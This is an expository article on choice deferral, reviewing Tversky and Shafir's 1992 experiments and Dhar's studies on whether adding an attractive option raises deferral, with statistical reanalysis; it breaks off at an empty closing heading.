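# Choice deferral and the effect of adding an attractive option

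## What choice deferral is and why adding an option should not increase it

Choice deferral means taking none of the options currently on offer. A shopper who leaves without buying defers, and so does a patient who asks for a week to think about two treatments. Much of the research concerns the claim that people who would take a good option if it stood alone become more likely to defer when a second good option is added. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) illustrates this with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had decided to buy an encyclopedia for his children. The bookshop had two attractive ones, he found it hard to choose between them, and he bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there.

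Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, had already made the general claim that adding or improving options can make people more likely to delay, look for something else or keep the default, and they reported several experiments that supported it. A 1995 study extended the idea to physicians, and other authors had cited that study 622 times by November 2025, according to Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*. Results from large recent studies conflict with this idea. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reported 40 replications with 26,703 participants that cast doubt on the original findings. Altinger, Maher, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple suggested care alternatives and decision-making of primary care physicians*, found that physicians were more willing to change a care plan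 when they saw several alternatives than when they saw one.

### Forms of deferral

People can decline to choose in several ways, and experiments do not always measure the same one. In *The dynamics of deferred decision*, Bhatia and Mullett (2016) describe someone who turns on the television and finds an action film and a documentary. That person can decide later, wait for other films, or not watch a film at all. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) let students in a shopping experiment avoid choosing by collecting more information about the products or by looking for new ones at the risk of finding the original products gone. A no-choice option is an answer that lets a participant take none of the offered options.

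Another form of choice deferral is keeping the status quo, which is whatever remains in place if the person takes nothing new. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, separates this from simply opting out. A tenant can compare the rent and location of a current lease with those of other flats, but opting out has no such attributes to compare. Anderson (2003), in *The psychology of doing nothing*, instead treats choice deferral and the bias towards the status quo as two of four separate kinds of decision avoidance. The other two are omission bias, a preference for failing to act over acting, and inaction inertia, the tendency to pass up an offer after missing a better one like it. The broader usage, which counts keeping the status quo as deferral, is more convenient for experiments on added options because they record both waiting and keeping the status quo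 as ways of turning down the offer.

The forms of deferral have different consequences. Waiting may forfeit a sale price, asking for another option may carry a fee, and rejecting everything ends the matter. People can also defer without finding the choice difficult. Someone who dislikes romantic comedies, for example, will readily stay at home if the cinema is showing three films and all are romantic comedies. A high rate of deferral is therefore weak evidence that people found a choice hard. It is more informative to compare two sets that differ only in the added option, and the case considered here is the smallest such addition, from one option to two. Choice overload, in which people decide worse or less often when a set grows from a few options to many, is a related topic with its own literature.

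### Value maximisation and regularity

The standard economic theory of choice assumes that people maximise value. Each option x has a fixed value for a person, written u(x), and the person chooses the available option with the highest value. Dhar points out that deferring is another option with its own value, u(defer). A person offered only x therefore chooses x if u(x) is higher than u(defer) and defers if it is lower. Adding a second option, y, changes neither of these values, so anyone who preferred x to deferring still has at least one option they prefer to deferring.

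Regularity is the corresponding rule for the choices of a group: adding an option to a set cannot raise the share of people who pick something already in it. Gerasimou traces the rule to work by Block and Marschak in 1960. Applied to deferral it reads

P(defer; x) ≥ P(defer; x, y)

where P(defer; x) is the share who defer when x is the only option and P(defer; x, y) is the share who defer when x and y are both available.

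To see why adding an option should not increase deferral, suppose 100 people each rank x, y and deferring, and each takes the highest-ranked one available.

| Ranking, best first | People | Choice when only x is on offer | Choice when x and y are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, defer | 25 | x | x |
| x, defer, y | 20 | x | x |
| y, x, defer | 20 | x | y |
| y, defer, x | 10 | defer | y |
| defer, x, y | 15 | defer | defer |
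| defer, y, x | 10 | defer | defer |

With x alone, 65 people take it and 35 defer. With both on offer, 45 take x, 30 take y and 25 defer. Adding y therefore draws 20 people away from x and 10 away from deferring. Different head counts would change the size of these shifts but could not reverse them, because no row of the table shows people switching from x to deferring. If nobody held the ranking "y, defer, x", deferral would stay the same. Schelling's behaviour fits none of the six rows, because he went without an encyclopedia even though he ranked each one above going without.

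Experimenters usually show the single option to one group and the pair to another. If they assign people to the groups at random, both groups should contain roughly the same mix of rankings, so a clearly higher rate of deferral in the group that saw the pair counts against regularity.

Real people are less steady than the ones in the table. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, report that people who see the same pair of gambles twice typically change their minds in about a quarter of cases. Regularity survives this. In what economists call random utility models, the values fluctuate and the person takes whatever ranks highest at the moment of choice. Deferring then has to beat x to win against x alone, and has to beat both x and y to win against the pair. Beating both can never be more probable than beating x:

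P(u(defer) > u(x) and u(defer) > u(y)) ≤ P(u(defer) > u(x))

In the logit, the most common model of this family, adding any option, however poor, makes deferral less likely, whereas regularity only rules out an increase. The logit gives each option, including deferral, a positive weight, and the probability of deferring is the weight of deferral divided by the sum of all the weights. If deferral has weight 1 and x has weight 2, a person who sees x alone defers one time in three. Adding y, also with weight 2, lowers this to one time in five.

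Regularity is also a weak condition in that it allows a new option to change which option is most popular. Rieskamp and colleagues retell an example from the economist Gerard Debreu, in which a music lover tends to prefer a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of the Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the Eighth, under another conductor, becomes available, the two recordings split the Beethoven purchases and the Debussy becomes the most likely single purchase. Regularity still holds because neither original recording has become more likely to sell than before.

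People do violate regularity in some settings. In an experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, 36 per cent of one group chose an elegant Cross pen over $6 in cash, and 46 per cent of another group chose it when they were also offered a plainly less attractive pen. That difference was only marginally significant (p < .10), but Rieskamp and colleagues review many similar studies and judge the violations robust. More deferral after adding a good option would therefore not be the only known violation of regularity. It would be odder than the pen result, though, because a bad pen makes a good pen look better, and there is no obvious reason why a second good encyclopedia would make having none more appealing.

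### When a new option carries information

Shafir and colleagues state that the rule applies only if the added option does not provide "new and relevant information". Suppose a buyer thinks there is one chance in ten that the next shop has an encyclopedia worth $40 more to the family, and that going there takes time worth $10. The expected gain is only $4, so the buyer takes the good encyclopedia on the shelf. But the buyer may take a second good one beside it as a sign that such offers are common. If the buyer now puts the chance at one in three, the expected gain is about $13 and the trip is worth making, provided the first shop will still have its stock tomorrow. In the terms of the table, the second encyclopedia has moved deferring up the buyer's ranking. Schelling may have reasoned this way, and the anecdote doesn't rule it out.

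Economists have worked out versions of this argument. Dhar summarises search models in which shoppers do not know the range of offers on the market and learn about it from the ones they see. Two people with identical tastes can then rationally differ over whether to keep looking because they have seen different sets of offers. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, applies similar reasoning to whole product lines. Buyers can infer something about what is worth buying from what a firm chooses to sell, and those who use that information can act sensibly while violating simple versions of the standard rules. Kamenica shows that choice overload can arise this way in a market.

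Waiting can also be worthwhile when the new option reveals nothing about other shops. Suppose each of two encyclopedias is equally likely to be worth $100 or $60 to a family beyond its price, independently of the other. An evening reading reviews, which the family values at $5 of its time, would reveal what each is worth. If the shop has only one, the family has no reason to read the reviews, since it would gain by buying whatever it learned. If the shop has two, buying either at once brings $80 on average. Reading first and then buying the better one brings $90 on average, because at least one is worth $100 three times out of four, and subtracting $5 for the evening leaves $85. The family therefore maximises value by buying at once when there is one encyclopedia and waiting when there are two. This does not violate regularity, because waiting to learn more is worth more when there are two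 encyclopedias to learn about, even though the questionnaire describes that option in the same words.

An experiment's design can partly rule out these explanations. In some of their studies, Tversky and Shafir showed participants every option they might later receive, so participants could infer little about what else was available. Ruling out the value of learning instead requires a no-choice option with a fixed content, such as a sum of cash that the participant keeps. The strength of an increase in deferral as evidence against value maximisation therefore depends on what participants believed they would get by deferring.

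### Decision conflict and the search for a reason

Tversky and Shafir's own explanation starts from decision conflict, the difficulty of choosing when each option is better than the other in some respect. If one encyclopedia is cheaper and the other more complete, the buyer has to trade price against completeness, and may not know how much more to pay for a more complete one. The psychologists Janis and Mann had used the term more broadly in 1977, in a passage that Gerasimou quotes, for "simultaneous opposing tendencies to accept and reject a given course of action". Their definition also covers a person torn over a single offer, but the claim about added options needs the narrower sense, in which the difficulty comes from comparing options.

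A value maximiser cannot get stuck like this. If the two encyclopedias are worth the same to them, they can toss a coin. Dhar distinguishes indifference, where a person does not care which option they get, from indecision, where the person is not yet ready to commit. Indecision comes from preference uncertainty, which means not knowing which option one prefers. Dhar expects this uncertainty to be greatest when the options are close in overall attractiveness, whether or not they involve large trade-offs, and so disagrees with Tversky and Shafir about what makes people hesitate.

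Shafir and colleagues built the idea of conflict into a broader account of choice based on reasons. They propose that people who have to decide look for a reason that would justify the choice to themselves and to others. When a store offers only one encyclopedia, its quality and good price give the buyer such a reason. If the store adds a rival of similar merit, the same reason supports both, so the buyer can't use it to choose between them. A buyer who finds no further reason puts off the purchase, perhaps permanently. On this account, a person can keep the status quo even though they prefer every available option to it.

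Some of the evidence that people choose on the basis of reasons comes from a task that did not involve deferral. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, which Shafir and colleagues recount, participants made two gift packages equally attractive by filling in a missing amount. One package held $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. The other held a coupon book worth $32 and an amount of cash that the participant chose, perhaps $10. A week later, participants chose between the packages they had equated. If value alone governed their choices, they should have split about evenly. Instead, 88 per cent took the package that was better on the dimension, cash or coupons, that they considered more important. The result supports the idea that people look for a justification when values are equal. But it also shows how easily they can find one, which makes it harder to explain why conflict would lead them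 to defer, as Schelling did when he came home without an encyclopedia.

Shafir and colleagues concede that explanations based on reasons are "essentially qualitative in nature and typically vague", and that almost anything can count as a reason after the event. Their account makes firmer predictions about dominated options. A dominated option is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none, like an encyclopedia that is both more expensive and less complete than the one beside it. Adding it creates no conflict and gives the buyer another reason to choose the better book, so deferral should stay the same or fall, whereas adding a real competitor should increase deferral. Under value maximisation, and with no new information, adding the dominated book should not change deferral, since nobody ranks it above the original, and adding the competitor can only reduce deferral or leave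 it unchanged.

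## The first experiments: Tversky and Shafir, 1992

*Choice under Conflict* appeared in *Psychological Science* in November 1992 and is four pages long. Its experiments let people avoid choosing by seeking another option, waiting, or keeping cash they already had. Another experiment changed a deadline instead of the options.

### Gambles and student apartments

Tversky and Shafir first had participants read through a list of 12 gambles. Each participant then saw two gambles and could either pick one or pay $1 to add a third to choose from, which the experimenters would draw at random from the list. According to Shafir and colleagues, participants played the gamble they chose and received a payment proportional to their winnings minus any fee. A parallel task used imaginary student apartments. Seeing another apartment was free, but anyone who kept looking risked losing one or both of those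 they had found.

Some participants saw a pair in which each option was better in one respect, which creates decision conflict. Others saw a pair in which one option dominated the other. Both pairs contained the same first option.

| Task | First option | Second option under conflict | Second option under dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 65% chance of $15 | 30% chance of $35 | 65% chance of $14 |
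| Apartments | $290 a month, 25 minutes from campus | $350 a month, 7 minutes from campus | $330 a month, 25 minutes from campus |

On average, participants asked for another option 64 per cent of the time under conflict and 40 per cent under dominance (p < .05). Shafir and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasons people could find for choosing one option over the other. A student comparing the two apartments 25 minutes from campus has a clear reason to choose the one that is $40 cheaper. But if the choice is between a $290 apartment 25 minutes away and a $350 one 7 minutes away, the student may not know whether living 18 minutes closer is worth $60 a month.

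Value maximisation forbids this order. For the gambles, let b be the dollar value of the best gamble a participant already has, and n the value of the one they would draw. Paying $1 is worthwhile only if

E[max(n − b, 0)] > 1

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. The left side is the expected improvement, since a participant who draws a worse gamble can ignore it. The better the gamble in hand, the smaller the expected improvement. Under dominance the best gamble in hand is the 65 per cent chance of $15, because nobody would rather have the same chance of $14. Under conflict that gamble is still there, so the best one in hand is at least as good. Anyone who would pay under conflict would therefore pay under dominance too, and the share who pay cannot be higher under conflict.

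A participant who values each gamble at its average payoff would value the 65 per cent chance of $15 at $9.75 and the 30 per cent chance of $35 at $10.50. Suppose one draw in three brings a gamble worth $13, and the other draws bring nothing better than what is already on offer. Under dominance, where the best gamble on offer is worth $9.75, a draw is worth a third of $3.25, or about $1.08, so the participant pays the $1 fee. Under conflict, where the best is worth $10.50, a draw is worth a third of $2.50, or about 83 cents, so the participant keeps the dollar. Tversky and Shafir instead found that participants were more likely to pay under conflict than under dominance.

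The list of 12 addresses the objection about information, because participants could learn nothing new from a good second gamble about what else they might draw. Paying the fee also taught them nothing about the two gambles they already had, since they could see the odds and prizes of both.

The proof is less secure for the apartments, because people who kept looking could lose what they had. Suppose a student likes the $290 and $350 apartments equally, and there is a one in four chance that only the $290 one will be taken during the search. Under conflict, the student would lose nothing if that happened, because the other apartment is just as good. Under dominance, the student would be left with the same commute for $40 more a month, so the expected loss from looking is about $10 a month. A student who otherwise expects to gain $5 a month by looking should therefore look under conflict but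 not under dominance, which matches the pattern that Tversky and Shafir reported. It is unclear how much the apartments contributed to the averages. Shafir and colleagues give 64 and 40 per cent after describing both tasks, while Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, gives the same figures after describing only the gambles in detail.

As these accounts describe the tasks, neither included a group that saw only one option, so the gap doesn't show that adding a rival makes people defer more. People might search just as often with one good gamble as with two rivals, but less often when a dominated gamble makes the good one look better, as the unattractive pen did for the Cross pen. That would still violate regularity, but through the familiar attraction effect.

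The comparison suggests that improving a set can increase deferral, since the conflict pair is the dominance pair with a poor option replaced by a good one. But improving a set can also reduce deferral. According to Bhatia and Mullett, Tversky and Shafir found that people deferred less between two highly valuable options than between two less valuable ones when the difference in value within each pair was the same. A value maximiser would also defer less in that case, because having a better option available leaves less to gain from deferring. A good new option could therefore make people more willing to choose because it is attractive, but less willing because it competes with the existing options.

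### Compact disc players

In an experiment with compact disc (CD) players, Tversky and Shafir compared offering one player with offering two. They asked students to imagine that they were thinking of buying a player, had not decided on a model, and were passing a shop holding a one-day clearance sale. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99, well below the list price, or "wait until you learn more about the various models". Another group could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, also well below the list price. The remaining students saw the same Sony beside an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

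| Players on offer | Students | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony alone | 121 | 66% | not on offer | 34% |
| Sony and good Aiwa | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

The Sony's share was 39 percentage points lower when the good Aiwa was beside it. Value maximisers switching to an Aiwa they preferred could account for at most 27 of those points, because the Aiwa's share was only 27 per cent. The other 12 points went to waiting. That is a net figure, so if some students who would have waited with only the Sony on offer bought the good Aiwa, then more than 12 in every 100 must have switched from buying the Sony to waiting. With the inferior Aiwa on offer, the Sony's share was slightly higher than when it was offered alone, and fewer students waited.

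Shafir and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, but the percentages and group sizes are enough to calculate them. With the Sony alone, 41 of 121 students waited, and with the good Aiwa added, 57 of 124 did. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who waited and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

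The increase is 12 points, plus or minus 12, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with an increase of 24 points. The z statistic is about 1.9, which gives a p-value of about .054 on a two-sided test and .027 on a one-sided test. Shafir and colleagues report p < .05, which fits a one-sided test. The difference matters little, because one more student waiting in the group with two good players would have brought the two-sided p-value below .05 as well.

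The small samples are a bigger problem. Suppose adding a good rival option really does raise the share of people who wait from 34 to 46 per cent. An experiment would need about 260 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. An experiment the size of Tversky and Shafir's would have roughly an even chance. If the true increase were only 5 points, each group would need about 1,450 people. Samples as small as Tversky and Shafir's could easily miss a real effect, and any significant results they did produce would tend to exaggerate it. This is one reason to take seriously the doubts that *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* raises using much larger samples.

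The results for the inferior Aiwa are no more precise when the comparison is with the Sony alone. The share of students who waited was 10 percentage points lower with the Aiwa added, with an interval from 23 points lower to 4 points higher. The share who chose the Sony was about 6 points higher, with an interval from 7 points lower to 20 points higher. The data therefore give little support to Shafir and colleagues' statement that students chose the Sony more often when the inferior player was also offered.

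The clearest difference is between the two pairs. Students waited 46 per cent of the time with the good Aiwa and 24 per cent with the inferior one. The gap is 22 points, with an interval from 8 to 36, and Shafir and colleagues report p < .005. Like the gamble experiment, this comparison sets conflict against dominance. If the percentages are taken at face value, a little under half of the gap arises because students waited less when offered the Sony and a dominated player than when offered the Sony alone. The gap is good evidence that the make-up of a pair matters, but weaker evidence that people defer more when a second good option is added to the first.

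Shafir and colleagues also acknowledge that shoppers could have learned something about their chances of a better deal from the added players, as they might from a second encyclopedia. An inferior Aiwa at $105 makes a Sony at $99 look like a rare find. Unlike the participants in the gamble experiment, these students had no full list of what else they might be able to buy, and the no-choice option offered them a chance to learn more.

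### Pens or cash

To test the information explanation, Tversky and Shafir ran an experiment with real goods and no opportunity to wait. Eighty students filled in a short questionnaire for $1.50. Afterwards, half of them could keep the money or trade it for a metal Zebra pen. The other half could keep the money or trade it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. All the students saw the prizes offered to them, heard that each normally cost a little over $2, and received whatever they chose.

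The share of students who kept the $1.50 rose from 25 per cent when the Zebra was the only prize to 53 per cent when both prizes were available (p < .05). A student with no strong preference between the prizes could have picked either and received something that cost more than $1.50 in a shop.

The fixed sum of cash makes this result harder to explain by what students inferred from the second prize. The $1.50 was the same whichever prizes were offered, and a student who kept it turned down the offer for good. The second prize could still have changed what students thought of the first. Someone who saw a pair of pens for about the same price might have decided that a single pen was poor value. But a value maximiser would keep the money only if they also thought the plastic pair was worth less than $1.50. That is possible, but less plausible than a shopper inferring that other shops have good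 offers.

Shafir's explanation is that people usually need more justification to depart from the status quo than to keep it, so conflict between the new options favours the status quo. Shafir adds that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, strengthens this effect. Loss aversion alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, because students in both would have given up the same $1.50.

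The estimate is again imprecise. The percentages represent 10 of 40 students and 21 of 40, and the same formula gives a difference of about 28 points, with an interval from 7 to 48 and a z of about 2.5. If three of the 21 students who kept the cash when they could have had either prize had taken a pen instead, the two-sided p-value would have risen above .05. Although it involved just 80 students making a decision about pens, the experiment is the cleanest comparison of one option with two in the 1992 article.

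Combining the pen and CD results gives a more precise estimate but requires further assumptions. The average difference, weighted by precision, is 16 points, with an interval from about 6 to 27. This average treats keeping cash and waiting to learn more as the same behaviour, even though the information objection applies much more strongly to waiting. It also assumes that no versions with weaker results went unreported. Even if these assumptions hold, the increase could be modest or large.

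### A questionnaire with different deadlines

Tversky and Shafir also offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Some had five days, some had three weeks, and some had no deadline. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) report in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* that 60 per cent returned it with the five-day deadline, 42 per cent with the three-week deadline and 25 per cent with none.

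Tversky saw this as a parallel to the other experiments. In *Decision Under Conflict*, a 1992 report to the US Air Force office that funded the research, he wrote that adding time can make people more likely to delay action, just as adding options can make them more likely to defer a decision. The cases are similar because a student with three weeks can still do everything a student with five days can, so the extra time should not stop anyone who wants the $5 from earning it.

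Every student had the same task and the same reward, so nobody had to choose between attractive options. The deadline changed only how long the offer lasted. Choosing whether to fill in a questionnaire on Tuesday or Wednesday hardly creates the kind of conflict that choosing between two good CD players does, even if each extra day counts as an option. The result therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a second option is added.

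Forgetting is a simpler explanation. Knowles and colleagues use a model by the economist Dmitry Taubinsky in which people intend to do a task but do not always have it in mind. Those who fail to foresee this put the task off because they expect to remember it later, and a longer deadline gives them more time to forget. Knowles and colleagues describe an experiment by Taubinsky in which 59 per cent of people completed a survey when they had two days and 42 per cent when they had 21. Reminders raised completion by 15 percentage points for the short deadline and 31 for the long one, to 74 and 73 per cent. A reminder does not settle a conflict between options, so the near-disappearance of the gap suggests that forgetting caused it.

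The effect of having no deadline also varies with the setting. Knowles and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people from the New Zealand electoral roll, asking them to take a five-minute online survey in return for a $10 donation to charity. They gave people about a week, about a month, or no deadline. The response rate was lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with none, whereas Tversky and Shafir's students had responded least when they had no deadline. In the New Zealand study, the reward went to a charity instead of the participant, and the invitation was a letter that people might leave in view at home. Knowles and colleagues note that Tversky and Shafir did not report whether their students had any such reminder, or when the questionnaires came back. Almost half of the New Zealand replies arrived within the first three days, and Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline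 gave people permission to put the survey off.

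## Experiments that vary how close the options are in value

When Tversky and Shafir replaced the inferior Aiwa with the good one, students had to trade price against quality and choose between two players of similar overall appeal. Either of these changes could have made more of them wait. Dhar ran experiments to find out which one matters, comparing offers of one product with offers of two.

Dhar attributes deferral to the options being close in overall attractiveness. If one option is only slightly ahead, further thought might reverse the lead, so people put off choosing. Deferring also keeps their options open and spares them regret over a poor choice.

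### Where the two explanations disagree

A student may like two apartments equally whether they differ only in rent and distance or also in size, condition and neighbourhood. Dhar argues that if trade-offs cause deferral, more differences should lead to more deferral, whereas if closeness in value is the cause, the number of differences shouldn't matter. The size of the differences provides another test. Dhar draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea that similar options create less conflict, so if conflict causes deferral, adding a near-copy of the first apartment shouldn't change how often people defer.

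| Option added to a good one | If trade-offs cause deferral | If closeness causes deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive, few differences | Deferral rises | Deferral rises |
| Equally attractive, many differences | Deferral rises further | Deferral rises by the same amount |
| Equally attractive, only minor differences | Little change | Deferral rises |
| Clearly inferior | Little change | Deferral falls |

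The middle column is partly Dhar's construction. Tversky and Shafir never tested the number of trade-offs, and Dhar concedes that conflict has no precise definition. The bottom row also doesn't distinguish Dhar's account from the reason-based account of Shafir and colleagues, which allows deferral to fall when the added option is dominated.

Closeness in value makes preference uncertainty more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the 1992 gamble experiment, the average payoffs of the two gambles differed by 65 cents under dominance and 75 cents under conflict, yet participants asked for another gamble more often under conflict. Dhar's account can accommodate this because nobody doubts that $15 beats $14 at the same odds. Dhar remarks that a choice between Paris and Paris plus a dollar is unlikely to leave anyone undecided.

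### Adding an equal or an inferior product

In study 1, Dhar asked 190 marketing students to imagine buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver, all on special sale. One group saw a single product in each category. Other groups saw that product beside an equally attractive one that differed on two features, beside one that differed on four, or beside an inferior one. Fifty other students had rated the products beforehand, and the average ratings within the equally attractive pairs did not differ significantly.

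For example, a Panasonic answering machine held 30 minutes of incoming messages and one outgoing message, while an AT&T machine held 15 minutes and two outgoing messages. Both cost $39.95. In the version with four differences, each machine also had two features that the other lacked, such as a time stamp on the Panasonic and a volume control on the AT&T.

| Response | One machine | Equal rival, two differences | Equal rival, four differences | Inferior rival |
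|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a machine | 58% | 42% | 45% | 77% |
| Wanted more information | 7% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Looked for other brands | 35% | 51% | 49% | 19% |

Some columns in the original add up to slightly less than 100 per cent. Over all four categories, students deferred 41 per cent of the time with one product and about 52 per cent with two equally attractive ones, a rise of 11 points. Adding an inferior product lowered deferral by about 14 points. Students deferred slightly less when the equally attractive products differed on four features than when they differed on two. Dhar then used four more problems in which the products differed only in minor ways, such as cameras with slightly different shutter speeds and weights. Adding the second product again raised deferral by 11 points.

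All of the rise in the four main categories came from students who wanted to look for other brands. Their share rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share who wanted more information about the products in front of them fell from about 12 to 9 per cent. This counts against the idea that students were waiting to learn which of the two products was better. It also fits poorly with Dhar's explanation, because someone who can't decide between two answering machines has little obvious reason to look for a third.

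The result for the number of trade-offs is weaker than it looks. The estimated difference is about 2 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 12 points less deferral with four differences to 8 points more, even if every answer is counted as a separate observation. An 8-point increase would be not far below the 11-point effect that Dhar set out to explain.

### Showing everyone the same products first

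Students who saw two good machines on sale might have concluded that sales were common and gone looking for a better one. In Study 2, Dhar tried to prevent this by showing each of 300 students the same five products in a category and telling them that these were on sale at one or more branches of a local chain. The first branch they visited had one or two of the five. They could buy there or go to another branch and look for other products, including the rest of the five. The categories were cordless phones, headphones, laptops and cameras.

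Students deferred about 36 per cent of the time with one good product and 47 per cent with two, which Dhar reports as a rise of 12 points. When the second product was inferior, deferral fell to 18 per cent. Dhar gives that fall as 19 points, although the figures for the four categories average about 17. Students in the different groups gave similar ratings of their chances of finding another sale.

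The rise in deferral is harder to reconcile with value maximisation here than in study 1, because a student who finds two of the five products in the first shop has fewer left to look for and so less to gain from another trip. Learning about the two products can't explain the rise either, since the only way to defer was to go elsewhere.

The fall in deferral after adding an inferior product has two parts. The better product's share rose from 64.5 to 74 per cent, and another 7.5 per cent of students bought the inferior one. Only the rise in the better product's share violates regularity, because some students may have preferred the supposedly inferior product to searching.

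Study 2 also varied the size of the trade-offs. Students deferred 47 per cent of the time whether the equally attractive products differed a little or a lot. Dhar takes this as evidence against trade-off difficulty as a cause of deferral, but larger trade-offs also widen the gap in value that each person sees between the options. Suppose half of a group of students value a minute of travel at $1 a month and half at $3. Two apartments that differ by 2 minutes and $4 in rent differ in value by $2 for every student. If they differ by 20 minutes and $40, the gap is $20 for every student, even though the average student still values the two equally. Dhar's theory then predicts less deferral with the larger trade-off. If harder trade-offs increased deferral, the two effects could cancel out and produce the flat result. The example also shows that equal average ratings don't establish that any individual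 found the options close.

### Thinking aloud

In Study 3, thirty undergraduates talked through six choices, each between two equally attractive options or between a good one and a clearly inferior one. They deferred 44 per cent of the time when the options were close in value and 22 per cent when they were not. To assess how close the options seemed to each participant, two judges counted the thoughts that favoured each option.

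When the options were close, students who deferred voiced on average 2.6 thoughts in favour of one and 2.4 in favour of the other. Those who chose voiced 2.6 in favour of the option they took and 1.4 in favour of the one they left. The deferrers' near-equal averages don't show that each of them was evenly torn, because Dhar sorted the choosers' thoughts by which option they chose but the deferrers' thoughts by which option came first. If half the deferrers had leaned heavily towards the first option and half towards the second, their averages would also have been nearly equal.

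Dhar avoided this problem in a further analysis by using the absolute difference between the two counts. Once that difference was taken into account, the type of pair had only a marginal effect on deferral (p < .10). This result fits the claim that closeness leads to deferral, but it also fits the simpler explanation that students who have already settled on an option then say more in its favour.

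Some students deferred even though one option was clearly better. They voiced 2.2 thoughts on average, compared with 5.2 for those who deferred between close options, perhaps because they quickly decided that neither option was good enough. *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral*, by Oberbauer, Su and colleagues, tests two rival explanations of deferral, that people can't single out a best option or that they find the whole set poor. The paper compares people's eye movements when they may defer with their eye movements when they choose a product or judge the set as a whole. Dhar's counts suggest that both explanations could be right, for different deferrals.

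### How many independent answers there were

Each student in studies 1 and 2 answered four problems. Someone who puts off buying a laptop probably tends to put off buying a camera too, so four answers from one student carry less information than one answer each from four students. Dhar's tests seem to ignore this. In study 3, 30 students gave six answers each. Treating these as 180 separate observations gives a chi-square of about 9.8 for the difference in deferral, close to the 9.7 that Dhar reports. If each student counted only once, the chi-square would be about 1.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

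The percentages and group sizes allow a rough check on the other two studies. The table below gives 95 per cent intervals under two extreme assumptions, that a student's four answers are unrelated and that they contain no more information than one answer. The correct interval widths should lie between the two. Dhar lists 58 students in one group of study 1, but this is probably a misprint for 49, which would bring the total to 190.

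| Comparison with one good product | Change in deferral, points | Interval if answers are unrelated | Interval if four answers are worth one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, equal product added | +11 | +2 to +20 | −6 to +29 |
| Study 1, inferior product added | −14 | −23 to −4 | −33 to +6 |
| Study 2, equal product added | +12 | +5 to +19 | −2 to +25 |
| Study 2, inferior product added | −17 | −24 to −10 | −31 to −3 |

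If r is the correlation between two answers from the same student, and each student gives m answers, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With four answers each, the rise in study 1 is significant only if r is below about .2, while the fall in study 2 is significant at any value of r. Dhar's evidence that adding an inferior product reduces deferral is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a good one increases it.

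The result for any single product is weak evidence. For speakers, deferral rose from 38 to 50 per cent when Dhar added an equally attractive pair that differed in four ways. Dhar marks that rise as significant at the .05 level, but the group sizes give a two-sided p-value above .2. But deferral rose for all eight products in the main tables of the two studies. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis point out in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) that psychologists usually choose their materials unsystematically and then average over them, which can hide a flaw in a few items. Dhar's average does not depend on one odd product, which is some reassurance, though Dhar did choose all eight.

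None of the students bought anything, and they lost nothing by turning down an imaginary laptop, so their rates of deferral are weak evidence of what people would do if their laptop were broken and a sale ended that day. Dhar acknowledges that more complex and realistic choices might weaken the effect. Dhar's article is one of the main sources for the claim that people defer more often when offered two options instead of one, and the 40 replications published in 2023 cast further doubt on that claim.

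### Closeness or dominance

Dhar describes the pairs containing an inferior product as dominated, so they differed from the equal pairs in having both a large gap in value and no real trade-off. Bhatia and Mullett show how to separate these two differences. For example, if two attributes matter equally, options scoring (7, 3) and (3, 7) are both worth 10, while options scoring (7.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 6.5) are worth 11 and 9. Both pairs have the same average value and require a trade-off, but only the second has a better option. If closeness itself matters, people should defer more over the first pair. Bhatia and Mullett cite later work by White and colleagues as support for an effect of this kind.

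Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bhatia and Mullett also describe a 1996 finding by Dhar and Steven Sherman that people choosing between two equally valuable options defer more when the options share their good features but have different faults than when they share their faults but have different good features. For example, two flats with the same view and garden, one damp and one noisy, would be harder to choose between than two noisy flats, one with the view and one with the garden. The options are equally valuable in both cases, so something about the comparison itself must also matter. Other researchers have found more deferral when options have different features than when they have different amounts of the same features. The answering machines with four differences had different features, yet Dhar's students did not defer more over them.

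Gerasimou builds closeness into a formal model. Each option has a strength u, and the probability of choosing x is

P(x) = [u(x) / sum of all strengths]^p, with p > 1

The remaining probability goes to deferral. If p is 2 and two options are equally strong, a person chooses each a quarter of the time and defers half the time. If one option is nine times as strong as the other, deferral drops to 18 per cent. This matches the contrast between Dhar's two kinds of pair. But the model also implies that a person offered a single option always takes it, so adding a second option, however poor, can only increase deferral. Dhar's students, however, deferred less when offered a good product and an inferior one than when offered the good one alone.

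### Later evidence on inferior options

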